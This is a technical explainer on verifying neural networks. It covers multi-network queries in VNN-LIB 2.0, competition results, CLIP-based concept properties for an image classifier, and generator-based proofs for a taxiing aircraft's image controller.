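Each declaration names a network and lists its inputs and outputs, each with a variable name, a number type and a shape. Here `real [2]` means a list of two real numbers, while a colour image might have the shape `[1,3,224,224]`. Indices start at zero, so `X[0]` is x1. Operators come before the numbers they apply to.

The user specifies the file for each declared network when starting the verifier, not in the declaration. The declaration's variable names don't have to match those in the file. An engineer can therefore retrain the controller or export it again and run the same query.

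This freedom introduces the risk that a user could swap the files without getting an error message, because both toy networks take two numbers and return one. The verifier would then search for an input with f ≥ 0.5 and g < 0.9 and might return (0.7, 0.7), where f is 1.1 and g is 0.4.

### What the verifier has to decide

Roy and colleagues define the meaning of a query as the question of whether, given the network files, some input assignment satisfies every assertion. An input assignment contains one tensor for each declared input. A program can test an assignment by running each network on its tensor, assigning the results to the output variables, and evaluating the assertions.

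In the toy query no assignment passes, so the correct answer is "unsatisfiable" and the property holds.

Only the assertions connect the networks, and the query would still be well formed without the two lines that contain `==`. Leaving out a link only adds assignments to the search, so it can cause false counterexamples but never a false proof.

An assertion that is too strict is more dangerous. If someone types 1.5 instead of 0.5 as the detector's threshold, no input satisfies the query, and the verifier "proves" the property for every controller. Removing the query's last assertion exposes such a vacuous proof, because the query stays unsatisfiable when it should become satisfiable.

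### Writing properties without "if" and "not"

Assertions can combine comparisons with `and` and `or`, but the grammar has no implication or negation. The stop-sign property needs neither, because its negation consists of two conditions that the query states as separate assertions.

Other properties take more rewriting. A counterexample to "the controller brakes if and only if the detector fires" is an input on which exactly one of the two happens:

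```
(assert (or (and (>= G[0] 0.5) (< F[0] 0.9))
            (and (< G[0] 0.5) (>= F[0] 0.9))))
```

An "if A then B" that remains after the negation, for example in an assumption about the inputs, has to be written as "not A, or B". With real numbers, "not A" can always be expressed exactly because each comparison in the grammar has an opposite. For example, "not <" is `>=`, and "not ==" is `!=`.

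The exception is floating-point arithmetic, where operations such as infinity minus infinity give a special value called NaN ("not a number"). Every comparison with NaN is false except `!=`. If a controller outputs NaN, the car doesn't brake, because f ≥ 0.9 is false. But f < 0.9 is also false, so a floating-point version of the query would miss the failure. Replacing the last assertion with `(assert (or (< F[0] 0.9) (!= F[0] F[0])))` would catch it, because NaN is the only value that doesn't equal itself.

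The grammar contains strict inequalities, but some tools don't support them. According to CAISAR's documentation, Marabou, PyRAT and α,β-CROWN did not accept them, so CAISAR treated "<" as "≤", a substitution described there as incorrect in general but common practice. The version of Agate in the 2026 competition couldn't read strict inequalities either. Replacing "<" with "≤" can't cause a false proof in a query like this one, which states the negated property.

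### Linking the inputs number by number

A comparison in VNN-LIB 2.0 relates single numbers, so the user has to give an index for every dimension of a tensor and can't write that two whole images are equal. Linking two networks that read 28 × 28 greyscale images takes 784 equalities, one for each pixel.

A short script can write these lines, but the verifier also has to use them effectively. If it treats the two inputs as separate boxes, it has 1,568 input variables to split instead of 784, and it computes bounds without using the link between the networks. The simplest fix is for the verifier to detect the equalities and replace one set of variables with the other.

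PyRAT's developers say its zonotopes let it handle relations between inputs and networks. A zonotope describes each quantity as a constant plus multiples of shared symbols that each range from −1 to 1. If both toy networks receive 0.5 + 0.5·e1 as their first input, the difference between the two inputs is exactly zero. Two separate intervals from 0 to 1 would allow any difference from −1 to 1.

Links can also contain arithmetic. Suppose, as in the previous section, that the controller reads numbers from −1 to 1 and the detector reads the raw values from 0 to 1. With the controller's input range adjusted, the first link becomes

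```
(assert (== X[0] (- (* 2.0 Z[0]) 1.0)))
```

One network's output can equal another network's input in the same way, which would connect an image generator to a classifier without merging them.

Every variable in a query has to be an input, an output or an internal value of some network, so if the controller and the detector each read a different reduced version of a raw image, no variable stands for the raw image. Sometimes algebra can eliminate the missing quantity. In Alberti and colleagues' CAISAR example, ε is the difference between two network inputs, so the query can limit that difference directly. Otherwise, the user can declare a small third network that takes the raw image and outputs both reduced versions. This again adds a preprocessing layer, but it leaves the two original files unchanged.

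### Copies and near-copies

To compare two runs of one network, the query declares it twice and marks the second declaration with `equal-to`. Here is the core of a query that checks whether the toy controller's output can fall when x2 rises:

```
(declare-network low
  (declare-input  A real [2])
  (declare-output B real [1]))

(declare-network high
  (equal-to low)
  (declare-input  C real [2])
  (declare-output D real [1]))

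(assert (== A[0] C[0]))
(assert (<= A[1] C[1]))
(assert (> B[0] D[0]))
```

This query is unsatisfiable when the bounds of the unit square are added. It takes a single line to require that the second input be at least as large in one run as in the other. To express the same condition, Boetius and Leue needed an extra network that sorts two numbers.

A network declared `equal-to` another must use the same model file, so two different files that compute the same function don't qualify. The input and output shapes and types must also match. A third copy must refer to the first declaration, not the second, which rules out circular references.

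The related keyword `isomorphic-to` marks networks that have the same graph but different weights, such as a controller before and after retraining. A solver can then compare the two networks piece by piece. Roy and colleagues expect both keywords to make solvers drastically more efficient, but they report no timings.

### Reaching inside a network

A query can also refer to values inside a network. The keyword `declare-hidden` gives a variable name to an internal tensor, which the query identifies by its name in the ONNX file. This name may change when someone exports the network again, and that could break the query.

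With hidden variables, a user could state the Audi property without cutting the waypoint network in two. Equalities would make the detector's input equal to the network's features at layer l, and further assertions would limit those features to the ranges they took on the training images. Any counterexample would then be a camera image instead of a list of neuron values.

However, the query would again include the early layers, which would make it much larger. A verifier could still try the late layers alone first, as the Audi researchers did.

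### Number types and operator versions

VNN-LIB 1.0 had no way to specify the type of numbers in a query. In version 2.0 each variable has a type, such as `float32` for 32-bit floating-point numbers, and both sides of a comparison must have the same type. The standard doesn't currently allow conversions between types, even from 16-bit to 32-bit floating point, which is harmless because every 16-bit number is also a 32-bit one.

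If the detector reads 16-bit numbers and the controller reads 32-bit numbers, the query can't link their inputs directly. The user has to convert one of the files or switch the whole query to real numbers.

The rule also limits `isomorphic-to`. Roy and colleagues give quantisation, storing a network's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time, as one of its uses. Two isomorphic networks may have different number types, but no assertion can compare their outputs if the output types differ. Declaring everything as real allows the comparison but may leave out some of the rounding that quantisation introduces.

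Files can also be incompatible because ONNX changes its operators over time, and each file records which version of the operator set it uses. If the files in a query use different versions, the solver should return an error, though relaxing this rule is under discussion. A reference detector from a certification body could easily be several years older than the controller. Someone would then have to convert one of the two files, and the proof would be about the converted file instead of the original, which was one of the objections to merging.

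The restriction follows from how the standard defines what a query means. ONNX has no formal definition of what its operators compute. Roy and colleagues therefore list what any network format must supply, including its number types and the exact function that each file computes. They call this list a network theory and define VNN-LIB in terms of it. Each version of the ONNX operators corresponds to a separate theory, and a query can use only one theory. They also used the proof assistant Agda to check that their definitions are consistent.

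The theory for ONNX itself is still unfinished. A working group formed in 2024 to define part of ONNX precisely, but it has announced no release date. For now, the competition uses ONNX Runtime 1.26.0 on an ordinary processor as its reference for counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the results reproducible but can't settle borderline cases independently of the implementation.

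### Real-valued queries

Roy and colleagues didn't want to exclude the many solvers that ignore rounding, so they added the type `real`, which the toy query uses. A query must use it for all variables or for none. By choosing it, the user explicitly allows the solver to ignore rounding and accepts that a proof may not hold for the program that runs.

The choice of type can reverse the answer. With a braking threshold of exactly 1.0, the toy query is unsatisfiable if its type is `real`, but it can be satisfiable with `float64` (double precision) because of the rounding error near (1, 0.5) described in the first section.

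If the solver works with real numbers, the practical remedy is to build a safety margin into each threshold. The query then uses a slightly higher braking threshold and a slightly lower detector threshold than the program does. If the query is still unsatisfiable and the margins exceed the possible rounding errors, the property also holds for the program. The user has to bound those errors separately, because a real-valued query contains no information about them.

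### Which verifiers accept several networks

A solver can support VNN-LIB 2.0 even if it accepts only one network per query, so developers can adopt the new format first and add harder features later. The standard includes a command that lists what a solver supports. The *VNN-LIB Solver Database* installs each registered solver, runs this command and records the output, so that users can search for a solver that fits their query.

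Daggitt also released parsers for C++, Python and Julia, which ran between 2 and 1,000 times faster than those of some existing solvers. With version 1.0, each team had written its own parser, so the tools accepted slightly different languages.

The 2026 competition adopted version 2.0. All 24 benchmarks in the regular track came in both versions, and tools could fall back to version 1.0 for features they didn't support. Since a 1.0 query can contain only one network, none of these benchmarks required a multi-network query.

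Four benchmarks in the extended track came only in version 2.0. Two of them list a single network. The other two, "isomorphic ACAS Xu" and "monotonic ACAS Xu", have 50 queries each, with a limit of about 100 seconds per query. The organisers had not yet received descriptions of them when they published the results, but the names match the standard's examples for `isomorphic-to` and `equal-to`, so each query very probably declares two networks. Five tools solved at least some of them:

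| Verifier | Isomorphic ACAS Xu | Monotonic ACAS Xu |
| --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN | 46 proofs, 4 counterexamples | 50 counterexamples |
| PyRAT | 40 proofs | 50 counterexamples |
| Vibecheck | 34 proofs, 4 counterexamples | 50 counterexamples |
| CORA | 28 proofs, 4 counterexamples | 47 counterexamples |
| NNV | no result listed | 50 counterexamples |

Vibecheck is a new tool that developers at Stony Brook University created with the coding agent Claude Code, and NNV is a MATLAB tool from Vanderbilt University.

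The monotonic queries show that these tools can read and link two networks, but not how well they can prove properties of them. Every property was false, and tools can often find counterexamples by trying many inputs. The isomorphic queries are stronger evidence, because α,β-CROWN settled all 50 and proved 46. A standard ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, so a pair has about 600, compared with 210 in the largest of Xie and colleagues' queries. But each network has only five inputs, far fewer than even a tiny image.

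Two networks with the same structure are also easier to verify together than a controller and a detector, which have no matching neurons to compare. None of the competition's multi-network results covers a controller paired with a detector. The organisers plan to move fully to version 2.0 next year, so tools such as SobolBox, which reads only version 1.0, will have to change.

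## A classifier and CLIP: a learned map between two representations

VNN-LIB 2.0 lets a user link several networks in one query, but the verifier still has to reason about all of them, and the models best at recognising what a picture contains are far too large for that. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) uses one of these models, OpenAI's CLIP, which is trained on images and captions, as the specification network for an image classifier, ResNet18. The query replaces CLIP's image encoder with a learned map from ResNet18's internal features to CLIP's. It then takes seconds to solve, but the result applies to the mapped features, which don't always match those CLIP computes from the image.

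### Concepts from captions

CLIP has two encoders. One turns an image into an embedding, here a list of 512 numbers, and the other does the same for text. Training made each image's embedding closer in direction to the embedding of its own caption than to those of other captions. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings measures this closeness, and is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. To classify an image with CLIP, one writes a caption for each class, such as "an image of a truck", and picks the caption whose embedding has the highest cosine with the image's embedding.

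Mangal and colleagues do the same with concepts such as "wheels" and "ears". They insert each word into about 70 caption templates, such as "a photo containing a …", and use the average of the resulting text embeddings as the concept's direction. This method doesn't require labeled images.

Their specification language, Con_spec, compares two concepts at a time. The statement "wheels > ears" is true of an image if the image's cosine with the "wheels" direction is higher than its cosine with the "ears" direction. Another statement, predict(truck), is true if "truck" is the classifier's top class. Users can combine such statements with "and", "or" and "not". The properties that the researchers tested look like this:

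predict(truck) → wheels > ears

Here the checked network is in the "if" part and the specification network is in the "then" part, the reverse of the stop-sign property. A counterexample is an image that ResNet18 labels as a truck even though "ears" is at least as strong as "wheels". The property is meant to test whether the classifier labels images as trucks for the right reasons, and doesn't require it to recognise every truck. The language can also express the other direction, such as "if the image has ears, the classifier doesn't label it as a truck", but the paper gives no results for it.

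### Replacing CLIP's image encoder

Let e be all layers of ResNet18 except the last. For an image x, w = e(x) is ResNet18's embedding, which also has 512 numbers. The last layer is affine and computes ten class scores, A·w + b. Let c be CLIP's image encoder. Taken literally, "wheels > ears" compares the cosine between c(x) and the vector for wheels with the cosine between c(x) and the vector for ears, so a query would have to include both e and c and take the pixels as input.

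*Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (2023) suggested a way around this. It reported that a single linear layer can translate the features of one vision model into those of another surprisingly well. Mangal and colleagues fit such a map,

r(w) = M·w + d

on 21,000 training images, choosing M and d to minimise the average of ‖M·e(x) + d − c(x)‖². They then redefine the strength of a concept as its cosine with r(e(x)) instead of c(x).

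With this definition, both the predicted class and the concept strengths depend on the image only through w. This implies Theorem 1 in the paper, which states that ResNet18 satisfies a property on a set of images B exactly when its last layer satisfies the corresponding property on the set of their embeddings, e(B). The proof is that each basic statement in the formula has the same truth value for x as for e(x), and "and", "or" and "not" preserve this.

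Unlike the lemma behind the Audi proof, Theorem 1 holds in both directions, because e(B) contains only the embeddings of the images in B. But nobody knows how to describe e(B) for a realistic set of photographs, so the researchers use a box around recorded embeddings, as in the Audi study. This means that a counterexample may again not correspond to any image.

The theorem does not require the map to be accurate. It would hold even if M and d contained random numbers, though "wheels > ears" would then be meaningless.

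### The query as a linear program

To check the truck property, the solver looks for an embedding w that satisfies all of these constraints. The vectors q_wheels and q_ears are the two concept directions.

| Part | Constraint |
| --- | --- |
| Region | lᵢ ≤ wᵢ ≤ uᵢ for each of the 512 features |
| Predicted class | the truck score in A·w + b is at least as high as each of the other nine |
| Map | z = M·w + d |
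| Negated comparison | cos(z, q_ears) ≥ cos(z, q_wheels) |

The last row is the only one that isn't obviously linear. A cosine is a dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors, so the row says

z·q_ears / (‖z‖·‖q_ears‖) ≥ z·q_wheels / (‖z‖·‖q_wheels‖)

The length ‖z‖ depends nonlinearly on the unknown w, but it appears on both sides of the inequality. Since it is positive, multiplying both sides by it removes it without changing the direction of the inequality. The other two lengths are constants we can compute in advance, so the resulting inequality is linear in z and therefore in w. This works only because each condition in the language compares two concepts on the same image. A condition such as "the cosine with 'wheels' is at least 0.25" would keep ‖z‖, and the problem would no longer be a linear program.

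Substituting the map into the last row leaves one linear inequality in w. For each pair of concepts, CLIP contributes only a weight for each of ResNet18's 512 features and a constant. The specification is therefore a linear detector on the checked network's own features, much like Audi's detector, but with CLIP in place of human labellers.

This also explains why the query must limit w to a region. The nine score comparisons constrain only nine directions in a 512-dimensional space. Moving w in any other direction leaves the predicted class unchanged but generally strengthens one concept relative to the other. Without the limit, a solver could almost always move w far enough to find a counterexample.

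To measure how badly a property fails, Mangal and colleagues add a variable ε to the "wheels" side of the simplified inequality and maximise it. Because ‖z‖ has dropped out of the inequality, ε equals ‖z‖ times the difference between the two cosines. A large ε can therefore mean that the concepts are in the wrong order by a wide margin, or only that z is long.

### A counterexample made from two good images

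A classifier with two features can show what such a program does. Suppose the truck score is w1 and the cat score is w2, and the map gives z = (w1, w2 + 0.1). Let "wheels" be the direction (1, 0) and "ears" the direction (0, 1), so that "wheels > ears" means z1 > z2. Two photographs of trucks have these embeddings:

| | w | z | Predicted class | wheels > ears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First photograph | (0.5, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.2) | truck | yes |
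| Second photograph | (0.9, 0.45) | (0.9, 0.55) | truck | yes |
| Solver's counterexample | (0.5, 0.45) | (0.5, 0.55) | truck | no |

The smallest box around the two photographs runs from 0.5 to 0.9 for w1 and from 0.1 to 0.45 for w2. The solver takes w1 from the first photograph and w2 from the second, and finds a violation of ε = 0.55 − 0.5 = 0.05. The cosines are about 0.67 for "wheels" and 0.74 for "ears". We don't know whether any image has this embedding. Giving each photograph its own box would remove the violation, but each "proof" would then cover a single point, which one run of the network could check.

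### Results for trucks and cars

The experiments used RIVAL10, a collection of 26,000 photographs in ten classes with labels for 18 attributes. ResNet18 classifies 96.73% of the test images correctly, and CLIP, using captions to classify them, gets 98.79% right. The map accounts for 78.6% of the variation in CLIP's embeddings (R² = 0.786).

Mangal and colleagues counted an attribute as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training images have it. For trucks, 6 attributes are relevant (wheels, tall, long, rectangular, metallic and text) and 12 are not, which gives 72 comparisons between a relevant attribute and an irrelevant one. The ten classes give 522 comparisons in total. They tried to verify only the comparisons that held on over 95% of the training images. The solver, SCIP, took at most a few seconds for each.

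They chose the box in three ways:

| Images used to set the limits | Violations for truck and car |
| --- | --- |
| A1: all images that ResNet18 assigns to the class | highest |
| A2: only those that it assigns correctly | lower than A1 for every property |
| A3: groups with similar patterns of neuron activity (11 boxes for truck, 10 for car) | lower overall than A1 and A2, with different properties holding in different boxes |

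For trucks under A1 and A2, "rectangular > patterned" had the lowest violation, while "wheels > colored-eyes" had a high one. Two truck boxes and one car box under A3 had no violations, but each contained only one image. Mangal and colleagues conclude that the properties hold only in small regions, as in local robustness proofs.

The A2 box lies inside the A1 box, so the maximum of ε over A2 can't be higher than the maximum over A1. The paper attributes the improvement from A1 to A2 to the removal of misclassified images, on which the properties are less likely to hold, but a smaller box can lower the maximum by itself. The lower values therefore don't show that the classifier uses better reasons when it is right.

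The researchers also checked CLIP alone, which needs no map. For each class, they took the mean and standard deviation σ of every feature and let each feature vary within 0.25σ, 1σ or 2σ of its mean. The solver found a counterexample in every case. The violation grew from about 0.3 at 0.25σ to about 6 at 2σ. Two cosines can differ by at most 2, so a violation of 6 must partly reflect the length of the embedding.

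### Embeddings that no image may produce

Many of these counterexamples may be artefacts of the boxes. A linear program always has a best solution at a corner of the allowed region. With 512 features and nine score comparisons, at least 503 features at such a corner are at their lowest or highest allowed value. Under A1, those extremes can come from hundreds of different photographs, and a single photograph is unlikely to produce them all.

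The boxes around CLIP's mean embeddings can also leave out real images. If the 512 features were independent and normally distributed, only about one embedding in 20 billion would have every feature within 2σ of its mean. Real features are correlated, so the true share is higher, but a box that is wide for each feature can still exclude most photographs. As a check, Mangal and colleagues generated pictures from the mean embedding for cars and got recognisable parts of cars, which shows that the centre of the box is sensible but doesn't test the corners.

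They acknowledge that noise in the region often caused the violations, and say that describing realistic inputs exactly is an unsolved problem. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) had the same difficulty with classifiers that screen prompts to language models for harmful content. It verified only the last part of each classifier, on boxes of internal values, and couldn't turn the solver's counterexamples back into text. Running the classifiers on the harmful prompts used to build the boxes was more informative, because several of those prompts already scored well below the safety threshold. An engineer can likewise test real photographs, because a photograph that violates the property is a real failure regardless of the box's shape.

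### When the map and CLIP disagree

A proof for a suitable box would cover every photograph whose embedding lies in it, but "wheels > ears" would still refer to r(e(x)). To carry the result over to CLIP, one needs what Mangal and colleagues call faithful alignment, which means that r(e(x)) = c(x) for every image x. They show two photographs on which the map fails this test badly enough to change the label:

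| Photograph | ResNet18 | CLIP on the image | CLIP's classifier on the mapped embedding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| plane | ship | plane | ship |
| ship | frog | ship | frog |

In both cases, the mapped embedding repeats ResNet18's mistake. Audi's detector has the same weakness because it also shares layers with the network being checked.

*Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by much the same group, counted such cases. ResNet18 misclassified 163 test images, of which CLIP classified 145 correctly. For 61 of these 145, the mapped embedding led to a different label from CLIP's own embedding. Hu and colleagues interpret these disagreements as errors in ResNet18's early layers, assuming that the map is good. A poor map could also cause them, and it's impossible to tell which is responsible from the count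 alone.

They also changed pixels slightly so that ResNet18 misclassified every image. For the altered images it labelled "truck", most of the comparisons expected of trucks held, although none of the images showed a truck. The property "if truck, then wheels > ears" can therefore hold on an image that contains neither a truck nor wheels.

Whether this is a defect depends on the purpose of the property. If an engineer wants to know which concepts ResNet18's features represent when it classifies an image as "truck", the mapped embedding is the right thing to examine, and agreement with CLIP on the image isn't necessary. For a safety requirement about what is on the road, the engineer needs information that doesn't pass through ResNet18.

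CLIP is also not always a reliable substitute for the picture. Hu and colleagues found that changes in brightness reduced its accuracy to 14.8%. The map also works better for some classifiers than for others. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, mapped classifiers' embeddings to CLIP and back, then measured concepts with detectors trained on human labels. In one example, the score for "horns" fell from 0.77 to 0.65 with the classifier ResNet18, but from 0.99 to 0.44 with VGG19. They suspect that VGG19 fared worse because the map has to compress its 4,096 features into CLIP's 512.

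### Does "wheels" mean wheels?

Mangal and colleagues state that their verification is sound only for the meaning that the map and CLIP give each concept. They respond to the lack of faithful alignment by arguing that someone has to validate this meaning on data anyway, so one can validate the mapped version directly. For each class, they measured how often the expected comparisons held on test images. The rates for trucks were consistently high, except in comparisons involving "text", and the results with the map resembled those with CLIP alone.

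This reply is reasonable for ordinary photographs, but it doesn't help at the corners of a box, where the solver finds its counterexamples and there are no photographs to test.

The test also can't distinguish "wheels" from "things that trucks have". If the "wheels" direction responds to trucks in general, "wheels > ears" will hold on nearly every picture of a truck, including one whose wheels are hidden. The property would then show little more than that images classified as trucks look like trucks. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) gives reason to worry about this. It found that CLIP often scored images without a given concept higher than images with it, with failure rates of 40–50%.

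Canizales and colleagues report a more direct test on images that contain wheels but no ears. A detector trained on human labels gave "wheels" a score of 0.92 on these images. When they removed CLIP's "wheels" direction from the mapped embeddings and mapped the result back, the score fell only to 0.79. Removing "ears" instead should have made little difference, but it reduced the score to 0.84, a drop more than half as large. The mapping itself may cause part of both drops, but the direction CLIP derives from captions seems to match the human label only in part.

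They also apply a correction that Mangal and colleagues don't describe. CLIP's image and text embeddings lie in two separate regions of the space, so a concept whose direction is closer to the average image embedding gets a higher baseline score on every image. Subtracting the average image embedding and the average text embedding reduces this bias. The averages are constants, so adding the correction to the linear program would probably keep it linear.

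Much of the later work has moved away from proofs about whole regions. Hu and colleagues record which comparisons usually hold for each class, then check new images against this record while the classifier runs. For one common type of attack, this caught 68% of the altered images and correctly passed 79% of the unaltered ones. Canizales and colleagues look for the smallest sets of concepts that are enough to keep a prediction on a single image. Their method assumes that restoring a deleted concept never changes the prediction to something else. This held in 53% to 99% of their checks, depending on the model and the class. *Attack logics, not outputs* (2025) searches for violations of concept properties to make networks more robust.

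*Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) also aims at guarantees, but for the predictions of vision-language models themselves. It works in the space that images and text share, so it needs no map from another classifier, but it still assumes that the cosine measures how strongly a concept is present.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends that large pretrained models help to produce specifications but not act as the authority that validates them. Daniel Neider, who also worked on the stop-sign property, is a co-author. For CLIP, an independent check could use the attribute labels that people gave each image in RIVAL10. Mangal and colleagues used these labels only to decide which comparisons to test. The labels could also show how often "wheels > ears" is true of trucks with visible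 wheels, and how often it is still true when the wheels are out of sight.

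## A taxiing aircraft: a generator that links the state to the image

Mangal and colleagues' solver could return embeddings that no image produces, because nobody could give it a description of the set of real images. A generator, a network that turns a few numbers into an image, provides one. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) uses a generator to verify a network that steers an aircraft along a runway. The safety property is about the aircraft's position and heading, but the network's only input is an image. The generator draws that whole image from the position and heading, whereas Wu and colleagues' generator altered a given photograph.

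### Four inputs instead of 128

The aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second. Its state s consists of p, the distance from the centre line in metres, and θ, the angle between the aircraft's heading and the runway. A camera on the right wing takes a picture, software reduces it to 8 × 16 grey pixels, and the checked network C estimates p and θ from these 128 numbers. A fixed formula turns the two estimates into a steering angle:

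φ = −0.74·(estimate of p) − 0.44·(estimate of θ)

Katz and colleagues wanted to prove that the aircraft stays on the runway, where p lies between −10 and 10, and that it ends up near the centre.

Specifying a range of positions and headings is much easier than listing every image that looks like a runway. The generator G therefore takes the state s and a latent vector z, and outputs an image. The two numbers in z account for differences between images taken at the same position and heading, such as how much of a centre-line dash is in view. Feeding G's output into C gives one network, C(G(s, z)), with four inputs.

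### Why a search over s and z is enough

Let O be the set of all images that G can produce from states in S and latent vectors in Z. For any property Q of the controller's output,

for all o in O: Q(C(o))

is equivalent to

for all s in S and z in Z: Q(C(G(s, z)))

An image is in O exactly when some s and z produce it, so a violation of either statement gives a violation of the other. This is Boetius and Leue's construction, except that the weights that determine which images O contains are trained instead of set by hand.

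A property in the second form can also refer to s, unlike a property of the image alone. For example, "if the aircraft is far to the left, it steers right" compares the output with the true position, so the merged graph has to pass s to the property as well as to G.

The toy controller shows how this works. Let s be the closeness of a stop sign, from 0.2 to 1, and z the fading of its paint, from 0 to 1. The generator is

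G(s, z) = (x1, x2) = (s − 0.2·z, s)

A closer sign looks redder and more octagonal, and fading removes some of the red. Since x1 never exceeds x2, the controller's second ReLU contributes nothing, and f = 3·s − 0.4·z − 1 whenever the first is active. The property "if s ≥ 0.8, the car brakes" needs no detector, because s already measures how close the sign is. The property holds because the lowest f in that range is 1.0, at s = 0.8 and z = 1, which is above the braking threshold of 0.9.

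### Training a generator that a verifier can handle

Katz and colleagues collected 10,000 images from a flight simulator, all from a 200-metre stretch of one runway, and recorded the state for each. They then trained a conditional GAN (generative adversarial network), which consists of two networks. The discriminator learns to distinguish real images from generated ones, and the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. The GAN is conditional because both networks also receive the state.

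The first generator used convolutional layers, which their verification tool couldn't handle, so they trained a simpler one with four hidden layers of 256 ReLUs. When they trained it against the existing discriminator, it seemed to draw only the gaps between the dashes of the centre line, a common failure known as mode collapse. Training it to copy the large generator's images worked much better, and they used that version.

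The first verification results showed that the specification included images with artefacts, which the generator often drew near the edges of the latent range, −1 to 1. Katz and colleagues cut the range to −0.8 to 0.8, which keeps 64% of the latent square. They report that this barely affected how well the generator covers the training images. But the theorem no longer covers images that only the discarded part could produce.

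### From one picture to a whole taxi run

A proof about a single steering decision doesn't show that the aircraft stays on the runway. Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify*, had already proved properties of single images by joining a generator to a network that estimates a car's distance from a lane marker. They checked whether the estimate was always within 0.25 metres of the true distance. In about 208 hours, an SMT solver proved the property for 218 of 400 small regions of distance and angle, found counterexamples in 56 and left 126 undecided. Each counterexample came with a distance and an angle, so a program could use it without anyone looking at the image.

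Katz and colleagues extended the guarantee to whole runs in three steps:

1. They divided the states into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. For each cell, a bound-propagation tool with branch and bound computed the lowest and highest steering angle over all states in the cell and all latent vectors.
2. From these angles, the equations of motion gave a range of possible next states. Every cell that overlaps this range counts as a possible successor.
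3. The cells and their successors form a graph, which an ordinary program can search.

The program finds the safe cells by starting beyond the edges of the runway and following the links backwards. The aircraft can never leave the runway from a cell that this search doesn't reach. The safe cells cover every starting position on the runway, provided the heading error is reasonably small. In the runway cells that remain unproved, the aircraft is near an edge and pointing outwards, so it probably has no time to turn.

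For the second property, the program starts from all positions on the runway with headings within 10 degrees and follows the links forwards. The set of reachable cells shrinks to a small region near the centre within 16 seconds of taxiing and then stops changing.

### Joining several time steps

The graph contains links that the aircraft could never follow. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) identifies two causes. The calculation combines the highest steering angle in a cell with every state in the cell, although only some of those states lead to that angle. It also rounds the result up to whole cells after every step.

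Their second example, a car that must brake before an obstacle, shows how large the error from rounding can become. The cells are 0.6 metres long, and the slowest cars move at most 1.5 centimetres per step, but a car at the edge of its cell nearest the obstacle can still cross into the next cell. The method then treats the car as if it could be anywhere in that cell, including at the edge nearest the obstacle, so it can cross into another cell at the next step. In the analysis, a car that has almost stopped 60 metres away can therefore reach the obstacle.

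Cai and colleagues made two changes. Composition adds the equations of motion to the merged graph, so the verifier bounds the next state directly and keeps track of which state led to which action. Unrolling repeats the generator, the controller and the motion several times in one graph, so that rounding happens less often:

| Method | Taxiing: cells in the final reachable set | Braking: cells proved safe, out of 10,000 |
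| --- | --- | --- |
| Katz and colleagues' method | 661 | 0 |
| Composition, one step | 383 | 0 |
| Two steps unrolled | 240 | 384 |
| Three steps unrolled | not attempted | 2,669 |

Unrolling greatly increases computing time. For the aircraft, going from one step to two raised it from 51 to 3,955 hours. On the braking problem, simulations found crashes from 3,463 cells, and 3,868 cells remained open even with three steps. When the car updated its braking 10 times a second instead of 20, only 7.4% of the cells remained open, although the car performed slightly worse.

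Each copy of the generator has its own latent vector, so the proof allows the surroundings to change arbitrarily from one image to the next. This is sound, but it means the proof also covers image sequences that no real run would contain.

The latent range in the braking problem is also extremely narrow. Cai and colleagues limit each of the four latent numbers to between −0.01 and 0.01, but list the generator's noise as normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Only about four in a billion vectors drawn from that distribution fall inside the range, so the proofs cover almost no variation beyond what the distance causes.

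### Steering without time steps

More frequent steering normally improves control, but it also adds steps and rounding. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) measured this on the taxiing aircraft and then removed the steps. In each cell, it replaced the joined generator and controller with a linear formula plus an error band, which a standard tool for differential equations can handle.

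| Steering updates per second | Share of cells found safe |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 89% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 0% |
| continuous | 84% |

The 84% figure is not yet proven, because it assumes that the merged network stays inside the error band. For about 80% of the cells, α,β-CROWN and nnenum could neither confirm nor refute this, even when α,β-CROWN had 12 hours. Most of the remaining cells passed, but a few had counterexamples that exceeded the band by around 5%. After the researchers widened the bands by 10%, the share of safe cells was 83%, and the verifiers still could not settle most of the checks.

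### Generators without noise, and noise with a meaning

Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) remove the latent vector in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, so their generator produces exactly one image for each state. They argue that there is no way to choose the right range for a meaningless number, and that a wide range makes the bounds useless. They tested the generator on three standard control problems with 96 × 96 pixel images. On CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, the verifier proved success for 85% of the cells from which the simulated system succeeded, compared with 76% for a GAN with latents. On a pendulum, the figures were 93% and 76%.

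These problems suit the method because the simulator draws one image per state. On a runway, light and markings vary, and a theorem proved using a generator without latents does not cover this variation.

Geng and colleagues also train the generator so that the controller reacts to each generated image as it does to the real one. This helps the generator preserve the details that affect the controller's decisions, but it makes the specification depend on the network under test. An engineer who retrained the controller would have to check the generator again and perhaps retrain it too.

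*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) keeps the latents but gives them physical meanings. For colour images of the braking problem, the latent is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees, so an engineer can see which conditions the proof covers. The generator has about 29,000 parameters, compared with 3.86 million for Cai and colleagues' colour GAN. It also reproduces unseen images better, scoring 0.823 to the GAN's 0.489 on a structural similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match.

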